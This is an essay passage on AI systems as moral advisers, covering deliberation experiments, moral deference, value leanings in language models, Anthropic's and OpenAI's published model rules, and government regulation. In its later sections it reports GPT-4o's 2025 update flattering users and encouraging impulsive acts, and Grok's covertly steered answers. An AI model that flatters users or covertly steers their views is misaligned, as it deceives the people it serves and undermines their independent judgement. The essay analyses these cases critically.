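*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes such a mediator, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question. A language model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticised a draft, and the model revised it. The researchers had trained the system on people's ratings to produce statements with high approval.

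The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain and covered divisive subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, though only about 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the mediation, but not after only reading one another's opinions.

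This way of influencing people has a good deal in its favour, because participants knew the mediator's purpose and could criticise its draft. But a statement can win approval by being vague, and someone has to decide how to combine the ratings. Suppose four members of a group rate one statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth rates it 1, while all five rate another statement 5. The first has the higher average, 5.8 against 5, but the second is better for the dissenter. Tessler and colleagues found, however, that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

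The parents might agree on a statement that they want their son to feel safe and will never smack him in anger. This could help the family a lot. But they might also settle on smacking him only for dangerous behaviour, because both can accept that. Their son would have no say in either agreement. If Anderson is right that moral opinion improves when the people it harms can challenge it, a mediator should at least point out who is missing from the discussion.

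*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the experiments showed AI can help groups agree, but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. A couple, for example, may gain more from talking than from approving a well-written statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* says there is relatively little empirical work on how well language models do these tasks.

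### Changing minds with evidence

Some moral disagreements rest partly on facts. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change stubbornly held factual beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and the chatbot replied to those reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) summarises the result as a 20 per cent average drop in belief, with no significant change after two months. A belief rated at 80 out of 100 would on average fall to about 64, so many participants must still have believed the theory to some degree.

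Costello and two colleagues later varied the chatbot's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. Most variations made little difference, but the effect largely disappeared when they told the chatbot to persuade people without facts or evidence. In another experiment, the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. These results suggest that the evidence changed people's minds, not politeness or a special trust in machines.

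That is encouraging, because presenting relevant evidence is one of the most respectful ways to influence someone. It can also change moral conduct without changing any values. Suppose a mother thinks a smack has an 80 per cent chance of stopping her son from running into the road again. She gives stopping him a value of 10 and his pain a value of −5. Smacking then scores 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3, so she smacks him. If good evidence lowers her estimate to 40 per cent, the score falls to −1 and she stops smacking him, although she cares about safety and pain as much as before.

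A father who counts the pain as only 1 point against smacking would still get a score of 3 after accepting the same evidence. He needs to reconsider how much his son's pain matters, and he can't learn that from a study. The evidence would be irrelevant to a father who thinks parents have a duty to smack whatever the results.

Facts can still affect values indirectly. A father who learns how frightened his son was may start to give the boy's pain more weight. Stories can help people see such things, as they did in the canvassing experiments. But nobody can check whether a chatbot has given a child's pain the right weight in the way a fact-checker can test its claims about the moon landing. Developers should therefore let an assistant argue firmly about what smacking does to children, but require it to say when it is making a moral judgement.

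### Right answers without understanding

Suppose a mother stops smacking her son only because an assistant told her it was wrong. He is better off, but she can't explain the decision to her sister, and she may not see that humiliating him could be wrong for similar reasons.

Philosophers call this moral deference. Landes and colleagues explain that people readily take a physicist's word that there are more than four phases of matter, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. Critics argue that deference stunts moral growth, that the resulting belief isn't really one's own, and that a person who defers adds nothing to their community's moral thinking.

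These objections are weaker when waiting to understand the reasons would harm someone else. A child benefits when his mother stops smacking him, even if she doesn't yet understand why it is wrong. People who know that they judge badly when angry may also be wise to follow advice first and examine the reasons later. And deference can be partial, as when someone changes their mind both because a trusted friend advised it and because the friend gave good reasons.

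Landes and colleagues ran three studies on whether people defer to AI or assess its reasons. They used everyday choices between self-interest and helping others, like deciding who gets the last slice of pizza. In the first study, participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from a language model rather than a human philosopher, but it persuaded them equally. In the second, participants dealt with a real model that had earlier given either sensible or irrelevant advice, which didn't affect how much its later advice persuaded them. In the third, the model gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than giving none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

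They conclude that people defer to each answer if it seems good enough, but the evidence is mixed. They had treated it as a sign of deference if advice persuades more when the adviser seems better, and they did not find this pattern. Good reasons may also have added nothing because participants already knew them. Someone told to pick up litter already knows why. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the chatbot supplied facts that people probably lacked, and those facts mattered. Still, if an unexplained recommendation works as well as an explained one, developers can't assume that adding reasons makes users think.

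Deferring to AI may also make people feel less responsible. In *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Mensch and Ochasi argue that AI advice can encourage moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards. For example, a father who feels guilty about smacking his child might stop feeling guilty once an assistant has approved it. This is plausible, but their argument is mainly theoretical, and they don't measure how often it happens.

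### Trust, and the religious users of chatbots

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Lara and Deckers had expected people to trust a good assistant more than a human adviser. Participants still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was rule-based, so distrust may give people limited protection. Jim Everett, one of the psychologists behind an earlier study, says in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that trust depends on whether people feel comfortable with an AI's moral reasoning, as well as on its accuracy.

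*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of 695 Americans in total. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in asking.

The psychologist David DeSteno, who worked on the research with Helen Zheng and Liane Young, described it in a July 2026 Washington Post article, *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*. DeSteno (2026) writes that religious people were more likely to see chatbots as having moral authority, and that this held after adjusting for a general tendency to seek moral advice.

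The surveys support a more cautious account. Religious people sought more moral advice from everyone, including sources unrelated to religion or AI. In the statistical model, this habit accounted for about 70 per cent of the link in the first survey and 45 per cent in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a little over a fifth in each. With both factors included, no significant direct link remained in the first survey, but a smaller one remained in the second. Religious practice also no longer predicted belief in chatbots' authority in the second survey after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics.

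DeSteno sees AI as a threat to the authority of religious bodies. Zheng and colleagues found more evidence that people use chatbots alongside other advisers, which would make it easier to get a second opinion. The surveys measured how often people asked for advice but not whether they followed it. Each survey also took place at a single time, so it can't show what caused what. People might come to see chatbots as authorities because they already use them.

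Believers do not accept every AI adviser. Giubilini and Savulescu imagined a version of their adviser that Catholic experts would program for people who want to be good Catholics. Zheng and colleagues write that Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024 and removed its clerical title within two days, after a public backlash.

### Losing practice at judging

People who hand over their moral decisions may also get worse at making them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Lara and Deckers raise this objection mainly against systems that would decide everything for people, but they worry that an adviser serving the user's own values might also do little to build moral skill. None of the experiments described here measured such a loss. A good way to test for it would be to give some people an AI adviser for a year, give others an assistant that questions them or no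 assistant at all, and then ask everyone to judge unfamiliar cases without help.

Even if nobody's skill declined, widespread deference could make a group's judgement worse. Suppose three friends each judge a certain kind of moral question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

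Now suppose all three follow an assistant that is right 75 per cent of the time. Each does better than before, but the group does worse than its old majority vote, which was right 78 per cent of the time, because all three now make the same mistakes. Real people's moral errors are often far from independent, as foot-binding shows, so the advantage of separate judgement may be smaller than this. But somebody has to disagree before a shared mistake can come to light. Lara and Deckers similarly argue that moral progress needs dissent.

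Their rule that the user answers first could help here, because it gives her practice and records what she thought before the assistant influenced her. But it also takes longer, and a mother with a screaming child may just want to know what to do.

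## Who decides which values an assistant passes on

When a mother asks an assistant whether to smack her son, other people have already helped shape the answer. Engineers chose the text the model learned from, testers compared its replies, and the company wrote down how it should behave. Her government may have banned some replies. She took no part in this and probably knows little about it.

### Values that nobody put there

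A model would lean one way or another on moral questions even if its developer had never thought about them. It learns by predicting text, and people's writing is full of praise and blame. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding basic moral categories in models' internal activity, which suggests that they can arise without any moral instruction. Training mostly on English text can tilt a model towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the tilt may persist even in models that work in many languages.

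*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices with those in the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models matched people's choices more closely. Developers are unlikely to have trained models for these dilemmas, so the resemblance probably comes from general learning. Resembling people doesn't guarantee good judgement. The survey measured how far people's choices depended on the victims' social status, and a model that copies people may copy any such bias.

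Leaving a model alone doesn't make it neutral, and changing its priorities is fairly easy. *Geometry of Values* (2026) set honesty, justice and autonomy against one another in dilemmas written in five languages. Models had trouble following a stated policy about which value should take priority. Some of their biases favoured a particular value, while others favoured an option because of where it appeared in the question. After a modest amount of extra training, even small models learned to put a chosen value first.

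### Growth before connection

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, tested models on 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. Each post offered two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. The researchers had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option, here fulfilment and stability. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92 per cent. The team then sorted the 2,288 different values into four groups: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

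Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had to pick an option in every dilemma without explaining why. A group's score is the average of how often the model chose it over each of the other three. If a model chose growth over connection in 62 per cent of the dilemmas between the two, over security in 56 per cent and over achievement in 50 per cent, growth would score 56 per cent.

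Benevolence and connection came last in all three models. Growth also ranked above security in all three, but did not differ significantly from achievement. Growth was significantly ahead of connection in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and forum. The models adapted somewhat to the subject, giving security more weight in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

Chen and colleagues' results show that the models share a tendency, but not that the tendency is a mistake. The right score depends on the dilemmas and need not be 50 per cent. Suppose 100 people ask whether to keep a friend or leave to pursue their own plans, and in 70 cases the friend treats them badly. An adviser who told those 70 to leave and the other 30 to stay would favour growth 70 per cent of the time without valuing growth more than friendship. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with those of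 sensible human advisers. They also used one of the tested models to label the values, and a real assistant would usually discuss both options instead of naming one.

A shared tendency can still matter when many people seek advice. Suppose 1,000 people are each deciding whether to take a distant job or stay near a lonely parent. If each asks a different friend, and 60 per cent of the friends recommend the job, 400 people hear the case for staying. If they all ask the same model and it tends to recommend the job, perhaps none of them will hear it.

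### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers can try to correct such leanings, or at least say which ones they intend. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that moved away from a simple list of rules, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. Anthropic says the document is a crucial part of training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

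OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

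Under the constitution, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It may appeal to emotion when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it should not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This applies the publicity test to a single conversation. The Hong Kong chatbot would fail it, because it was instructed to hide which way it was pushing people.

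In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI makes promises about its own conduct as well as the model's. It promises never to use hidden instructions in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. The first promise covers only OpenAI's own products. Other developers can give the model a point of view, although Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, on the February 2025 version, reported that they were not allowed to present the model as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda.

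Both companies want their models to be restrained on contested moral questions. Anthropic asks Claude to discuss the arguments about an issue such as abortion but, by default, to keep its own opinion to itself, as many professionals do with the public. Its constitution also warns against giving vague answers to avoid controversy. OpenAI's position has changed. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the 2024 Spec had a default of not trying to change anyone's mind. Constantin reports that under the current version, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

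Much depends on which questions count as contested. Hand's criterion, that a question is contested if the evidence and arguments allow more than one conclusion, could help, but somebody still has to apply it. A Swedish reviewer and a Gambian one might disagree about whether the morality of smacking children is contested.

The two documents take similar positions on users' independence of thought. Anthropic wants Claude to encourage people to think for themselves and to respect their right to reach their own conclusions. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI defines supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

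Mowshowitz quotes a passage from OpenAI's current Spec about a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Under this rule, a model should not act on the belief that someone will later thank it. This seems right, because such a guess is hard to check and a persuasive model could make it come true.

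Anthropic says Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars the use of its models for large-scale manipulation. This is one of the red lines that OpenAI sets above its ordinary rules, and Mowshowitz says the 2026 revision left them unchanged. Neither company sets a numerical threshold for identifying a breach. An assistant could favour growth over connection across millions of conversations without any one of them looking like manipulation.

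OpenAI says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But in the same article, it accepts that deciding what is helpful and safe is "inherently value-laden". In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would break the Model Spec if it first demanded an ethical justification. That choice is defensible, since selling tobacco is legal and adults can judge for themselves. But it ranks a person's freedom above the harm the product will do, and many doctors would rank them the other way.

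Critics have found gaps in both documents. The legal scholar Yuval Shany complains that the constitution reveals little about how Anthropic uses it in training or where the company's more specific guidelines come from (his article is summarised in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). He also thinks it avoids the possible conflict between Claude's loyalty to Anthropic and the public's need to trust it. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed or played down passages about kindness and loving humanity while describing the change as a cut to style guidance. Care remains one of the five values, and nobody has yet shown that the cut affected the advice people get, but it is an odd change to make if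 models already tend to put connection last.

### GPT-4o and Grok

Writing a value down does not ensure that a model has it. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when, in April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A few testers had felt that something was off, but the model scored well in the company's other tests and users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The flattery came in large part from users' approval, though nobody had decided that the model should flatter people.

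The written rule was still of some use because, as OpenAI argues, a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a fault or something the company intended. But flattery has remained a problem. On the day the new Spec came out, OpenAI changed GPT-6 to make it less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The change applied to the free and cheapest plans but not to the main model on the Plus and Pro plans.

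Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a clearer case of hidden steering. In February 2025, users discovered that its instructions included a line to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The company said someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. It then published Grok's instructions and promised to monitor them round the clock.

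Mowshowitz had worried about this kind of power in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, because whoever controls a platform's top-level rules can redirect the whole system. Publishing the instructions makes abuse easier to catch. Lawfare notes that Anthropic shares its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, while other companies have kept theirs private. But outsiders can't easily confirm that a published prompt is the one in use, and a company can also steer a model through training, which leaves no trace in the prompt. People caught both changes to Grok because the changes were crude. An instruction to mention one side's arguments slightly more often might have gone unnoticed for years.

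### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if the provider did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour. A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects the person's autonomy.

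The ban applies only where there is significant harm, so it covers much less than what people ordinarily call manipulation. If an assistant used an invented study to persuade a father to stop smacking his son, the ban would probably not apply, because it is hard to see significant harm. It would be more likely to apply if the invented study persuaded him to beat the boy. There is a good reason for the narrow wording, since a law that threatened fines for every misleading moral argument would give officials a great deal of power over speech. But the law therefore leaves most influence on values to the companies.

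The ban has applied since February 2025, and since August of that year regulators have been able to fine offenders up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator announced a fine under the ban in its first year. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025, but for breaching privacy law.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that would, for example, incite people to overthrow the state. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard for these assessments, a provider tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent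 of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in a second bank. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those in a third, which covers subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so a provider can't pass by having the model refuse everything.

Most enforcement under this system happens before the public sees a product. Providers had completed the filing for 346 services by the end of March 2025. Newer rules on human-like companions have been in force since July 2026. As first drafted in December 2025, they barred providers from manipulating users' emotions or setting out to replace their social lives, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft also required training data to fit core socialist values. It would protect lonely users from companies that want to keep them talking, but would still let the state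 decide what they may hear.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the government's budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts. A vendor can comply partly by disclosing its system prompt or specifications, and one that breaks the terms may lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. Because the penalty is a lost contract and not a fine, enforcement is hard for outsiders to follow.

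The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Supporters of the order can reply that some models had distorted facts to serve those aims, and that a government should not pay for this. But singling out one side's ideas as dogma is itself taking a position on what is neutral. The disclosure rule is easier to defend, because it would expose a slant in either direction.

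### The five questions, put to companies and governments

The arrangements differ most in who chose the aim, by what means they pursue it, and who can refuse or answer back.

| | Who chose the aim | Means | Refusing and answering back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Company staff, with some feedback from outside | Training and standing instructions | Users can complain, change many defaults or switch, but have no vote |
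| EU ban on manipulation | An elected parliament and national governments | Fines and orders to withdraw a system | Companies can go to court, and voters can replace legislators |
| Chinese rules | Government agencies | Tests and filing before release | Users choose among permitted services and have little room for public opposition |
| US purchasing order | The president | Contract terms | Vendors can forgo federal sales, and voters can choose another president |

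Nobody knows yet whether these arrangements change what people believe as well as how they act. The companies' documents and the governments' rules directly govern what models say. The chatbot experiments were too short to show whether people adopt the values of the assistant they use. It would be especially hard to find out in China. Unlike thought reform, a filtered chatbot doesn't make anyone say they agree, so a user may find the approved answer useful, ignore it, or privately think it absurd.

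What happens when the pressure ends is just as unclear. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within days, but it could not take back the advice people had already received. Someone who had ended a friendship because the model praised the idea would still have had to repair it. Another president could also revoke the US order, but models trained to satisfy it might stay in use for some time.

### Published values and neutral answers

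Because the companies published these texts, outsiders can criticize them. Shany complained about missing details, and Mowshowitz compared the new Spec with the old one line by line. A customer who dislikes one company's values can also look for another company. OpenAI says that anyone in the company may propose changes, that staff from many departments approve them, and that public feedback has led to many revisions.

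Users still did not choose these values, and most will never read them. The Societies for the Reformation of Manners were also open about their aims, but that did not help the people they blacklisted. A company can also ignore the feedback it invites. Switching to another assistant helps only if the alternatives differ. Chen and colleagues tested three models from three companies in two countries, and all three leaned the same way on growth and connection.

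Letting each user choose the assistant's values would answer this complaint, but it would not protect the son of a father who believes in smacking. Mill's harm principle supports a limit on that choice, and the father should not be the one to set it. The limit should be narrow, and the people who set it should have to defend it to those it binds. Elected legislators are better placed to do that than a company's staff, though they are slower and may know less about how the models work.

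Aiming for neutrality still involves choices about values. OpenAI leaned towards neutrality in February 2025, when it told its models to avoid steering users and to help them make their own decisions. But when a mother asks about smacking, even a balanced list or a refusal can influence her. If the assistant reported what most people think, its answer would differ between Stockholm and Banjul. If it reported only the research, somebody would still have to decide which effects on the child to mention.

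Some answers are still fairer than others. An assistant can apply the same standard of evidence to both sides, include the strongest objection to its own conclusion, and admit when it is making a moral judgement. Asking it the same question from opposing sides tests part of this, but the test works best when a dispute has two recognised sides, and even then somebody has to choose them. In the argument about smacking, both sides are usually adults, so the test can leave out children's views.

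When an assistant discloses its leaning instead of presenting its answers as neutral, users know what to correct for. They may still correct too little, as they did in the writing-assistant experiment.
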